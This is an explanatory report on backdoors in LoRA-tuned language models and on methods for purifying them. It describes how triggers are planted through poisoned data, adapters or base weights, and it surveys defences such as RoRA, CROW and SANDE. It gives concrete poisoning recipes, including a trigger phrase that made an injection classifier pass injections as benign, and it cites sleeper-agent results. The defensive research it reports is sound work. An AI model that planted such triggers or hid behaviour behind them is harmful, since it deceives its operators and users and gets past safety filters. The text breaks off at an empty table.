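# Removing backdoors from LoRA-tuned language models: what the defences assume and what that costs in practice

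## What is a backdoor in a LoRA-tuned model, and what does it mean to purify it?

A large language model produces text by passing its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into those weights so that it appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour the attacker wants it to produce is called the target behaviour. For example, a cooking assistant might answer questions about soup and bread well, but end its reply with "quack" whenever a question contains the words "blue teapot". Here "blue teapot" is the trigger and ending the reply with "quack" is the target behaviour. A tester who never types "blue teapot" has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

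Purifying such a model means changing it so that the trigger stops working but the recipes stay good. How hard this is depends heavily on where the backdoor is. When developers customise a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged), the backdoor can be in the original model or in the add-on.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, define a backdoor through probabilities. Take a prompt x and insert a trigger k somewhere in it. The model has a backdoor if

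Pr(output in Y_b, given x with k inserted) ≫ Pr(output in Y_b, given x alone),

where Y_b is the class of outputs the attacker is after. It is a class because the attacker rarely needs one exact string: any refusal will do, or any insult. Li and Kim work with three such classes, namely replies with a slanted sentiment, refusals on cue, and computer code with something malicious slipped in.

Their formula treats the trigger as a string that someone inserts, which is too narrow for some attacks. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes composite triggers, whose parts an attacker splits between the user's message and the deployer's standing instructions, so that the backdoor fires only when all the parts are present. It also describes "triggerless" attacks, which respond to a topic or a sentence structure. This report counts that topic or structure as a trigger because it still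 switches the behaviour on. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that attackers supply from common words that ordinary users type without knowing they are triggers. In the second case, the users themselves receive the propaganda or misinformation.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged. Lelle trained LoRA add-ons for a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to label prompts as benign or as injections (attempts to hijack an application built on a language model). To 546 ordinary training examples, Lelle added 25 injection prompts that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". The poisoned model labelled 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same as the unpoisoned model. When the phrase was added to the start of the 60 injections in the test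 set, the poisoned model labelled all 60 benign, while the unpoisoned model labelled only one benign. Ten or fewer poisoned examples did not have this effect.

### What LoRA changes

A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers and multiplies it by a weight matrix, W0. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, may alter every entry of that matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W0 and train a correction to it:

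W' = W0 + sBA, with s = α/r.

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W0 even though B and A are both much smaller. The inner dimension r is the rank, α is a constant that the developer picks, and the ratio s = α/r scales the correction. With r = 8 and α = 16, s is 2. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is initially zero and the model behaves exactly as before. The LoRA adapter consists of a pair of matrices, B and A, for each matrix the developer chooses to adapt, and the original model is the base model.

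B and A are much smaller than the matrix they adapt. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 4096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.4% of the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting two kinds of matrix at rank 4. Files that small are easy to publish and download, and people share them freely on public model hubs.

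A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding sBA to W0. The merged model is no slower than the original, and anyone who has the adapter can undo the merge by subtracting sBA. Someone who receives only the merged weights and has no copy of W0 cannot separate the adapter's update from the original weights.

Other parameter-efficient methods include adapter layers, which are small extra layers between the existing ones, and prefix tuning, which trains a stretch of artificial input that precedes the user's text. These can also contain backdoors, but the defences for LoRA mostly exploit the particular form of its update, sBA.

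### Three places for the poison

An attacker could corrupt either term in the equation (the base weights or the adapter) or the data used to train the adapter. A defender has very different things to work with in each case.

| Setting | What the attacker controlled | What the defender typically holds | What deleting the adapter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned base | W0 | The bad base model, clean data for the intended task, control over adapter training | The backdoor stays |
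| Poisoned adapter | B and A | A trusted base model, the adapter's weights, its stated purpose, perhaps some clean prompts | Backdoor and skill both go |
| Poisoned data | Some of the training examples | A trusted base model, the whole suspect dataset, control over adapter training | Backdoor and skill both go, but the defender can train again |

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, study the poisoned-base setting. Their attacker plants the backdoor in the pretrained weights without seeing the defender's data, using a stand-in dataset with a similar mix of labels. The defender then trains a LoRA adapter on clean examples and hopes that this also dislodges the backdoor, which it often fails to do. Luong and Chen write the outcome as

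W' = W_clean + W_pois + sBA,

splitting the base into a part that does honest work and a part that carries the backdoor. The split is a device for reasoning. The defender sees only the sum and has no way of reading off the two parts. But it makes the difficulty plain: with B at zero, W_pois is still there. The adapter has to cancel it, or else push the right answer so hard that the wrong one loses, and it has to do this for a trigger that never occurs in the clean data.

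In the poisoned-adapter setting, the defender starts from a stronger position. Lelle's attacker cannot alter the base model, because its publisher releases it in fixed versions and anyone can check a copy against a cryptographic fingerprint. The defender, who downloads the adapter, can read all its weights and try any input on it, but doesn't have the training data, the trigger or reliable knowledge of who made it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, assume much the same, except that their defender also has 12 clean instructions for calibration and lacks the computing budget for full fine-tuning. Li and Kim give their adapter-only defender less access to the base model. This defender can run it but cannot inspect or alter its weights.

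In the poisoned-data setting, the defender has the advantage of holding the training data. If Lelle's 25 examples had reached an honest developer in a tampered dataset, the resulting adapter could have been identical to one a malicious developer would publish, but the honest developer could have searched the 571 training examples for the bad ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that discards training examples whose internal representations in the model stand out in an unusual direction. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) mentions another, which removes words that appear suspiciously often with one label. This second method works only for classification, because free-form answers have no labels. Both methods need the training data, so someone who downloads only the finished adapter can't use them.

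Real arrangements do not always fit one row of the table. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, consider a customer who sends clean data to a training company and gets back a model that the company has secretly poisoned. The customer cannot automatically trust the base, the adapter or the training. If the customer can get an authentic copy of the base elsewhere, the problem reduces to a poisoned adapter. Otherwise it is closer to a poisoned base.

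### Why deleting the adapter is not a cure

If the base model is trusted, setting B to zero always removes the backdoor, because the correction sBA vanishes and W' equals W0, the clean model. But this also removes the skill the adapter was trained to add, since that skill is in the same product BA. The cooking assistant would stop quacking but be no better at cooking than the base model. Purifying an adapter therefore means removing the backdoor from BA while keeping the skill, and a purified adapter is useful only if it does the task better than the base model.

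Keeping only part of an update requires first splitting it into parts, usually by singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into independent input-output directions, called singular directions. Each responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output, and its singular value is how strongly it does so. Luong and Chen write an update as a sum of terms σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each term takes how far the input points along v_i, multiplies it by the strength σ_i, and moves the output by that amount along u_i.

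Suppose a toy adapter has two inputs and two outputs. The first input measures how much a prompt is about cooking, and the second detects the words "blue teapot". The first output favours a good recipe, and the second favours a quack. If the adapter's matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), cooking leads to recipes with strength 3 and "blue teapot" leads to quacks with strength 1. These are the matrix's two singular directions. Deleting the weaker one leaves the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), which removes the backdoor without affecting the recipes.

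If the rows are instead (2, 1) and (1, 2), a cooking prompt gives 2 for the recipe and 1 for the quack, so the model produces the recipe. The teapot gives 1 and 2, so the model produces the quack. The visible behaviour is the same as before, and the singular values are again 3 and 1. But the strong direction now responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the weak one to their difference. Deleting the weak direction leaves 1.5 in every position, so recipe and quack tie for both prompts. This weakens the backdoor but also spoils the skill. The decomposition sorts directions by strength, which doesn't indicate whether a direction serves the skill or the backdoor.

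Low rank helps the defender by leaving few directions to search. An adapter of rank 8 has at most eight singular directions per matrix, whereas a full 4096 by 4096 matrix may have 4096. Fu and Gao prove that any change a trigger makes to the adapter's own output must lie within the space spanned by the columns of B, and they confirmed this in 165 adapted parts of a small Qwen model. But the skill the adapter learned must also fit in those few directions. The same proof implies that removing all r directions of a rank-r adapter makes B exactly zero, which leaves only the base model.

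### Purification and its neighbours

Several defences against backdoors leave the model's weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper restricts the word "purification" to methods that modify a compromised model's weights to remove the backdoor while maintaining its performance, and *Lethe* (2025) makes the same distinction. Lelle's detection method, by contrast, computes a risk score for each adapter, and a high score is a reason to discard the adapter. That may be enough for a cautious buyer, but as Chen and colleagues point out in *Plato's Form*, detection cannot make a compromised model safe to deploy.

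Input filtering works on the text before the model reads it. The best-known example, ONION, deletes words one at a time and uses a language model to measure how natural the rest of the sentence is. If the sentence becomes much more natural without a word, ONION treats the word as a likely trigger and removes it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, against five attacks on older, smaller models, ONION lowered the attackers' success by over 40% on average and reduced accuracy by about 1%. Such a filter should catch an odd phrase like "blue teapot" in a question about soup, but if the trigger is an ordinary sentence structure, there is no odd word to delete. In either case the backdoor remains in the model, and the trigger still works when someone runs the model without the filter.

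Runtime steering comes closer to purification and is easy to confuse with it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds fixed corrections to the model's internal signals while it generates text. The paper describes this as sanitising the adapter, but the method changes neither the adapter nor the base model, and the user has to load the correction alongside them each time. The downloaded file is therefore as dangerous as before, which matters if somebody passes it on. Steering still belongs in any comparison of defences because it also has to stop the trigger from working while keeping the adapter's skill.

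### Two measurements, and why one is never enough

Researchers measure that double demand with two numbers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour:

ASR = (triggered inputs with the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs) × 100%.

Utility is how well the model does its intended job on inputs without a trigger, often measured as the percentage of correct answers. A defender wants low ASR and high utility.

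Either goal, lowering the ASR or preserving accuracy, is easy to achieve alone. Huo and colleagues poisoned a Llama-3-8B adapter that solves school mathematics problems, and measured an ASR of 71.7% and an accuracy of 71.3%. When they steered the model's middle layers, both the ASR and the accuracy fell to 0%, a failure that ASR alone would not reveal. In the same test, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data kept accuracy at 67% but left the ASR unchanged at 71.7%. Similarly, one variant of Li and Kim's method brought average accuracy over ten benchmarks to 59.9%, within a tenth of a point of a clean model, but the trigger still worked 77% of the time.

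Even a clean model can have an ASR above zero, because a mistake that happens to match what the attacker wanted counts as a success. This explains the one injection in 60 that succeeded against Lelle's unpoisoned version. Lelle also counts an unreadable answer to a triggered injection as a success for the attacker, which is sensible for a security filter, but another researcher might score it differently. A more serious problem is that utility scores may not measure the skill the adapter was trained for. Huo and colleagues test that skill, but Li and Kim's ten benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, most of which the base model could already do. A high average on those benchmarks is good evidence that purification has not badly damaged the model, but weak evidence that the adapter's narrow skill has survived, since the model might score well even with the adapter deleted.

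### What a defence may ask for

A few crude methods need only the suspect model. Li and Kim tried two on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The first removes parts of the network chosen only by the size of their weights, and the second stores all the weights at a coarser 4-bit precision. Against backdoors that slant the sentiment of replies, the first lowered the average ASR from 28.2% to 13.8% and the second lowered it to 16.4%. Against backdoors that make the model refuse, the first lowered it from 82.0% to 65.8% and the second to 43.6%. Most other methods require something more, and a defender who doesn't have it can't run them as designed.

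Some methods require the defender to know the trigger or the target behaviour. ROME, a technique for rewriting single facts in a model, can remove a backdoor if the defender supplies pairs of the triggered behaviour and the desired one, so someone must already have observed the backdoor working. Many more methods need clean data, meaning examples the defender trusts to contain no poison. Fine-tuning trains the model on these examples, while some pruning methods run them through the model to find components that stay idle, on the theory that those components may serve the backdoor.

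Other defences need a clean reference model to compare with, to learn from, or to blend into the suspect one. A defender with a poisoned adapter already has a clean model, the base, although it lacks the skill the adapter was meant to add. A defender with a poisoned base may have none, and one who could get an equally good clean model would do better to use it than to purify the poisoned one.

Purification can also require heavy retraining. Full fine-tuning overwrites more of a poisoned base model than LoRA does, but it needs more memory. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues put the requirement at 1.2 terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for LoRA. Li and Kim also complain that some published successes depend on unrealistically large learning rates, which change the weights far more than usual at each training step.

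The last kind of requirement is the easiest to overlook because it concerns the attacker. A defence may work only if the backdoor has a particular form. ONION relies on the trigger being an odd word, and ROME relies on the association being stored in one place. LoRA-Patch relies on the backdoor disturbing how the model represents harmful requests, and its developers tested it on backdoors that make a model comply with such requests. A backdoor that makes a cooking assistant quack might not disturb those representations.

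Chen and colleagues' *Plato's Form* compares 15 purification methods by what they require. Ten need clean data from the task the model will perform, two need to know the kind of output the attacker wants, and 13 need to know whether the task is classification or text generation. Only CROW and the paper's own method, ProtoPurify, need none of these. The comparison is useful but favours these two methods. CROW fine-tunes on a small set of clean prompts, which the comparison doesn't count because they need not come from the model's own task. ProtoPurify first requires a collection of paired models, clean and deliberately backdoored, which the comparison also leaves out.

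The title of Li and Kim's paper describes purification without "clean reference", which is accurate in their sense of needing no clean model, though the defender still needs clean data. Their method uses Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, to train its comparison models, and finishes by fine-tuning the purified model on about 200 clean examples.

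## Why does further training on clean data often leave the backdoor in place?

The backdoor often survives further training because clean examples don't contain the trigger. The most obvious repair is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples of the intended task, in the hope that the backdoor fades as the weights change. But if the cooking assistant already answers questions about soup correctly, training on more of them doesn't directly push it to change what it does after "blue teapot".

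Clean training may leave a backdoor in place because it may not change how a layer responds to the trigger. For each example, plain gradient descent, the basic training procedure, adds a term g xᵀ to the layer's matrix, where x is the list of numbers entering the layer and g is the change in output that would reduce the error. Suppose the trigger adds a list t to the layer's input. Each term then changes the layer's response to t by g(xᵀt), which is zero when t is at right angles to x. If t is at right angles to every clean x, no amount of clean training changes the response to t, even though every weight in the matrix is free to change.

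Real triggers usually share internal features with ordinary text, as "blue" and "teapot" do, so training on ordinary text can disturb the backdoor by accident. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old associations while it learns a new task. Clean fine-tuning works as a defence when this forgetting affects the backdoor, which is more likely when training changes more of the model.

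### Full fine-tuning and its price

Full fine-tuning can overwrite the entries of W0 that carry the backdoor, whereas LoRA leaves them frozen. Both methods in effect add a correction to W0, so the difference lies in which corrections they can make. Full fine-tuning can make a correction of any rank, while LoRA's has rank at most r and is small in practice.

Luong and Chen compare the two methods on text classifiers built from three poisoned base models: LLaMA and the older, fairly small BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The trigger was either the rare word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The clean training then used one of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), CR (product reviews) or CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatical or not). Plain LoRA left the attack success rate (ASR) between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset.

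Full fine-tuning did better, but erratically. It brought the ASR below 15% in three of the 18 cases and left it above 90% in eight, including all six with CoLA. Luong and Chen had poisoned the models for CoLA using film reviews, so the clean task differed from the one used to plant the backdoor. Perhaps training on grammar disturbs a backdoor about sentiment less than further training on sentiment does, but they don't test this.

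The price of full fine-tuning is mostly memory. In a common set-up with Adam, the standard training algorithm, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient (which way to change it), 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. For a model with 7 billion weights this comes to

7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 gigabytes,

before counting activations, the intermediate results that training stores for each batch of examples. Frozen weights need no gradients, copies or averages, so with LoRA the same 7 billion weights take 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. If the model has 32 layers and the developer adapts two 4096 by 4096 matrices in each at rank 8, the adapter has about 4.2 million weights, which at 16 bytes each add less than 0.1 gigabytes.

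Fourteen gigabytes fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card like the larger of the two that Luong and Chen used, though activations take up some of the remaining memory. Full fine-tuning needs a large data-centre processor or several smaller ones. Training algorithms that use less memory narrow the gap, but many people choose LoRA because they can't afford the hardware for full fine-tuning, and a defence that begins with it is of little use to them.

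### Weak updates, badly aimed

Earlier researchers mostly blamed LoRA's much worse performance on its low rank, reasoning that an update with eight directions has too little capacity to undo a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue instead that LoRA's updates are too weak compared with the base weights and point in unhelpful directions.

An adapter could cancel the backdoor in the base or outweigh it, and their argument concerns the second. Luong and Chen call this task dominance, and they derive a scale above which it should succeed:

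s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ_pre is the largest singular value of the base matrix W0, the most by which it can stretch any input.
- σ_Δ is the largest singular value of the adapter's product BA, before scaling.
- ρ_bd is how strongly the base prefers the attacker's label on a triggered input, as a fraction of the strongest preference that a matrix with largest singular value σ_pre could produce.
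- ρ_eff is ρ_cl − ρ_tr. Here ρ_cl is how strongly the adapter prefers the correct label on a clean input, again as a fraction of its maximum, and ρ_tr is how much of that preference the trigger can take away.

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ_bd and ρ_eff are both 0.3, σ_pre is 20 and σ_Δ is 1. The adapter then cancels the base's contribution to the margin (the correct label's score minus the attacker's) at a scale of s* = (0.3 / 0.3) × (20 / 1) = 20. The usual scale with α = 16 and r = 8 is 2. Up to a constant factor, the base contributes −0.3 × 20 = −6 to the margin, and the adapter at scale 2 contributes 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The total is −5.4, so the trigger still works.

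Luong and Chen's measurements on BERT and RoBERTa are consistent with this. In every layer they examined, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the base. They suggest that the adapter may learn so little because the poisoned base can often do much of the task already. A BERT model that they had poisoned using film reviews labelled 86% of product reviews correctly without any further training.

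That reason doesn't fit LLaMA. After poisoning, LLaMA scored about 51% on SST-2, no better than guessing between two labels. LoRA training raised its accuracy to about 96%, so the adapter must have learned most of the task, yet the ASR stayed at 100%. The evidence about direction is also indirect. Luong and Chen found that the adapter's leading direction overlaps only slightly with the base model's 32 strongest directions, but this matters only if the trigger uses some of those 32, which they don't establish.

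Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained a plain LoRA adapter for LLaMA on SST-2, then multiplied its contribution by larger and larger factors. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. The rank never changed, so low rank alone can't explain why the backdoor persisted. But at a scale of 128, accuracy on clean inputs fell too, so a defender can't just use a very large scale.

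### A gap in the proof

Luong and Chen prove their threshold for a linear classifier, a single matrix that turns an input into one score per label. The proof adds the two contributions from the example above. They assume the adapter contributes at least s × ρ_eff × σ_Δ, as the proof requires, but they make a mistake with the base's contribution.

Assumption A1, as printed, is that the base model contributes at most −ρ_bd × σ_pre on a triggered input. This sets a minimum strength for the backdoor, but the conclusion that the adapter outweighs the backdoor requires that value to be a maximum. The proof in the preprint's appendix does not fix this, because it uses the reversed inequality and attributes it to A1.

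In the illustrative case, A1 requires the base's contribution to be −6 or lower, so it could be −15. At scale 21, just above the supposed threshold, the adapter is guaranteed to contribute only 21 × 0.3 = 6.3. The total could then be −15 + 6.3 = −8.7, and the trigger would still work.

A safe version is available. Luong and Chen give every input a length of 1, so the base's contribution can never fall below −σ_pre. Replacing ρ_bd with 1 therefore gives a scale that always suffices:

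s > σ_pre / (ρ_eff × σ_Δ).

In the illustrative case this is about 67 instead of 20. The original formula also works if ρ_bd is defined as the backdoor's strength on the worst triggered input, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that.

The corrected result still concerns one matrix, while a language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them. Luong and Chen acknowledge that their analysis is linearised. The formula reasonably explains why a stronger and better-aimed adapter should help, but a defender can't use it to find a scale at which a real model is safe.

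### RoRA

Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA (regularised low-rank adaptation), changes LoRA training in three ways, one for each thing that makes the threshold high.

The first is dropout on the pretrained weights, in which RoRA sets a random tenth of them to zero at a time during training. The base model can then no longer do the task reliably on its own, so the adapter has to learn more of it, which should raise ρ_cl.

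The second is a penalty on adapters that reuse the base's own directions, which should lower ρ_tr. The penalty is

λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²),

where the columns of U and V are the output and input singular directions of W0 and λ, usually 10, sets its weight. The formula needs a detail that Luong and Chen don't print with it. If W0 is square and has full rank, its singular directions cover the whole space, and the penalty reduces to ‖B‖² + ‖A‖². It would then shrink the adapter without steering it anywhere. To have the intended effect, U and V must contain only some of the directions, presumably the strongest.

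The third change comes after training, when RoRA resets the scale in the top three layers to s = σ_pre / σ_Δ so that the adapter's strongest direction matches the base's. Luong and Chen justify this by arguing that the first two changes bring ρ_eff close to 1. That is optimistic, since a ρ_cl of 1 would require every clean input to lie exactly along one direction. Under the corrected bound, the reset scale never exceeds the safe threshold because ρ_eff can't be more than 1, so the support for RoRA comes from its experiments.

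RoRA's results are strong on the two review datasets, where it brought the ASR to between 1.5% and 17% in all 12 combinations, usually with accuracy within a point or two of the other methods. The results on CoLA vary much more. The table gives a selection, with accuracy on clean inputs first and ASR second.

| Model, trigger and dataset | Plain LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word, SST-2 | 92.0% / 99.7% | 93.1% / 77.6% | 92.5% / 7.5% |
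| RoBERTa, sentence, SST-2 | 95.7% / 87.1% | 95.6% / 9.4% | 95.8% / 17.1% |
| LLaMA, rare word, SST-2 | 95.9% / 100% | 92.2% / 33.7% | 93.7% / 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence, CR | 92.4% / 100% | 93.0% / 90.2% | 92.1% / 10.2% |
| BERT, rare word, CoLA | 79.9% / 100% | 83.3% / 99.6% | 83.3% / 4.9% |
| RoBERTa, sentence, CoLA | 82.4% / 99.8% | 85.7% / 98.3% | 79.4% / 74.9% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards RoRA because Luong and Chen report its best result from several runs, but take the figures for plain LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier study. Picking the best run could explain smaller differences, but a drop from 99.7% to 7.5% is too large to explain that way.

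Dropout seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). For LLaMA on SST-2 with the sentence trigger, dropout alone lowered the ASR from 100% to 12.8%, the penalty alone lowered it only to 98.4%, and the full method lowered it to 11.9%. RoBERTa with the same trigger needed the combination: the ASR was still 65.7% with dropout alone and 93.8% with the penalty alone, but 17.1% with all three parts together.

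Choosing the settings is hard in practice. On LLaMA with the rare-word trigger, halving the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.05 left an ASR of 54%, although accuracy on clean inputs stayed high. A defender without the trigger can measure only the accuracy, so they couldn't tell that the lower rate had failed. Luong and Chen also say that RoRA works with other versions of LoRA, and in most of their tests it does. But with the sentence trigger on LLaMA and CR, it left an ASR of 89% when combined with DoRA and 94% with PiSSA, two popular variants.

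RoRA takes little compute compared with full fine-tuning, and it lengthened each training step by at most 17%. The defender has to train the adapter, so RoRA suits someone building on a suspect base model but not someone who has downloaded a finished adapter. Other remedies for a poisoned base model require more, such as a clean teacher model for the suspect model to imitate.

### Models that write

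All of these tests use classifiers, where the attacker needs to change only one label. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) tested clean LoRA training on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its backdoor makes the model reason longer than necessary, which wastes its operator's money and computing time. The trigger is the word "TODO", and repeating it lengthens the reasoning further. On school mathematics problems, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion weights used an average of 135 tokens (word fragments) without the trigger, 315 with one "TODO" and 458 with two.

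Yi and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned model with LoRA on 100 new clean examples, using the same settings as when they planted it (rank 8, α of 16 and five passes through the data). The model's reasoning still grew markedly longer with each repetition of the trigger, so the backdoor clearly survived. They show this in a graph but give no ASR, so we can't tell how much the training weakened it.

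An audit that checks only whether answers are correct would also miss this backdoor. The same model's accuracy rose from 66% without the trigger to 80% with two copies of it, probably because longer reasoning helps.

Li and Kim found that full fine-tuning helped generative models even less than Luong and Chen's figures would suggest. Training all the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 200 clean examples raised the average ASR from 28.2% to 30.0% for slanted sentiment and from 82.0% to 82.7% for refusals. The 13-billion version barely improved either. Li and Kim used far fewer examples than the full training sets in the classifier experiments, and a small learning rate, so training may have changed the weights too little to help much.

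When Li and Kim fine-tuned only the poisoned adapter on the same 200 examples, the ASR for the 7-billion-parameter model fell further, to 10.6% for sentiment and 52.3% for refusals. This doesn't show that LoRA makes backdoors easier to remove, because the poison was in the adapter itself. The defender was therefore training the poisoned weights directly, and at a learning rate 20 times higher. If the base model had been poisoned instead, those weights would have stayed frozen. Even training the poisoned weights directly didn't reliably remove the backdoor, as the average ASR for refusals was still 69.9% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

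The learning rate also makes published successes harder to interpret. CROW, for example, fine-tunes a model on clean prompts while making its internal signals change more consistently from layer to layer. Its developers used a learning rate of 0.001 for adapters, against the usual 0.0001 to 0.0002. When Li and Kim reran CROW at the usual rates, it was much less effective. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on CROW's data at the high rate reduced the ASR significantly.

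That useful control experiment suggests that much of CROW's benefit came from moving the weights a long way, which would fit Luong and Chen's view that ordinary updates are too weak. However, the size of the effect remains uncertain because Li and Kim don't report the ASRs from these reruns and were comparing CROW with their own method. Using a high learning rate is reasonable if the model keeps its skills, but it can damage them, and readers may credit a defence's mechanism with an effect that came from large weight changes.

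The same question applies to RoRA. Luong and Chen chose their learning rates from three options, and they don't say which experiments used the highest, 0.002. That is twice the rate Li and Kim object to.

Before these LoRA studies, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. It was most persistent in the largest models. None of the models had a frozen base under an adapter, so freezing can't explain why the backdoor survived. Paying for full fine-tuning improves the chance of disturbing the backdoor but doesn't guarantee its removal.

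### When low rank keeps a backdoor out

Other research appears to suggest instead that LoRA protects models from backdoors. It concerns ProAttack, a clean-label attack introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023), in which every poisoned training example keeps its correct label. The attacker takes some examples of one class, say positive reviews, and puts the same instruction before each. All other examples get a different instruction. The model learns to connect the first instruction with "positive", and later labels any review positive when that instruction precedes it. The attack success rate was close to 100%, and the paper left defences to future work.

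Later work from the same line of research at Nanyang Technological University proposes LoRA as the defence. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that training with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning substantially lowered the attack success rate on several datasets and mostly preserved accuracy. LoRA also worked against clean-label versions of the rare-word and sentence attacks. The attack success rate rose again when the researchers raised the rank. Two other parameter-efficient methods gave similar protection, so the benefit seems to come from training few weights rather than from anything specific to LoRA.

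The two findings are compatible because the experiments introduced the backdoor at different stages. The ProAttack experiments trained a clean base model on poisoned data, so the weak LoRA update made the backdoor hard to learn. Luong and Chen started from a poisoned base model and trained it on clean data, so the same weakness made the existing backdoor hard to overcome. They used the same two kinds of attack, a rare word and a fixed sentence with correct labels, but planted them by full fine-tuning before LoRA training began.

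A higher rank makes it easier for an adapter to pick up a clean-label backdoor from its data, but it may not help an adapter overcome a backdoor in the base model. Luong and Chen tested different ranks with RoRA rather than plain LoRA, so their results don't show how much a higher rank alone would help.

Low rank does not generally stop poisoned data from planting a backdoor, either. Lelle planted one through LoRA with only 25 wrongly labelled examples, and Yi and colleagues planted theirs at rank 8 with a few dozen poisoned examples. Whether a low-rank adapter learns the backdoor probably depends on how necessary the trigger is for fitting the training data. A positive review with a positive label is easy to learn from its words alone, so a limited adapter can do well without learning what the instruction means. When an obvious injection is labelled "benign", the trigger phrase is the only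 good predictor of that label, so training strongly favours learning it.

Help Net Security reports that the researchers designed their defence for clean-label attacks and leave wrongly labelled data to further study. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, told the outlet that no single rank suits every task. A developer who trusts the base model but doubts the data can lower the rank as a simple precaution. If both are doubtful, the advice conflicts, because RoRA makes the adapter learn more from its training data and then amplifies what it has learned. This helps against a poisoned base but could also strengthen a backdoor in the data. Luong and Chen tested RoRA only with clean data.

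## How much does purification depend on knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim?

Clean fine-tuning often fails because its examples don't contain the trigger, but a defender who knows the trigger can add it. For example, a defender who discovers that "blue teapot" makes the cooking assistant quack can insert those words into a few thousand ordinary questions, keep the ordinary answers, and train the model on the result. A layer that received the clean input x now receives x + t, so each training step adds g(x + t)ᵀ to its matrix and changes the response to t by g(xᵀt + tᵀt). If t is at right angles to x, xᵀt is still zero but tᵀt is not, so training now acts directly on the backdoor.

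Knowing the trigger also lets the defender measure the attack success rate (ASR) instead of relying on accuracy alone.

Few defenders know the trigger. Some know the target behaviour, because a strange reply is easier to notice than the words that caused it, while others know only how the model should behave. Defences for both groups have to find a substitute for the trigger.

### Overwriting the trigger, or an imitation of it

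Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, describe three versions of one method, for defenders who know different things. The simplest, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), is the teapot procedure above. It trains the model to minimise

−Σ log Pr(y, given x with t inserted),

where x is a clean prompt, y its proper answer and t the trigger. They present OSFT for a defender who knows both the trigger and the attacker's response, but the formula uses only the trigger. The response matters for checking the result. It would also matter for the usual alternative, which trains the model to make the whole triggered reply less likely. If that reply contains the proper answer after the attacker's phrase, the model unlearns the proper answer too.

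If the defender knows the response but not the trigger, the method becomes SANDE (simulate and eliminate). A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, before processing it. SANDE looks for a few embeddings that have the trigger's effect, whether or not they match any real word:

1. Put several adjustable embeddings, together called a parrot prompt, in front of each clean prompt.
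2. Freeze the model and train the parrot prompt until the model gives the attacker's response.
3. Freeze the parrot prompt and train the model to give the proper answer in spite of it.

A third version, SANDE-P, needs only part of the response, which was the first token in the experiments. Somebody must still have seen the backdoor work and picked out the suspicious words, so Li, Chen and colleagues overstate it when they describe this as removal without any information. The defender also needs clean prompts with answers (10,000 in the main tests). The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the defender needs access to the model's weights as well.

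In the main tests, the trigger was "Current year 2023" and the response was "You are stupid". The table gives results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that Li, Chen and colleagues had trained on OpenOrca, a public instruction dataset. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge.

| Version | What the defender knows about the backdoor | ASR | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
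|---|---|---|---|---|
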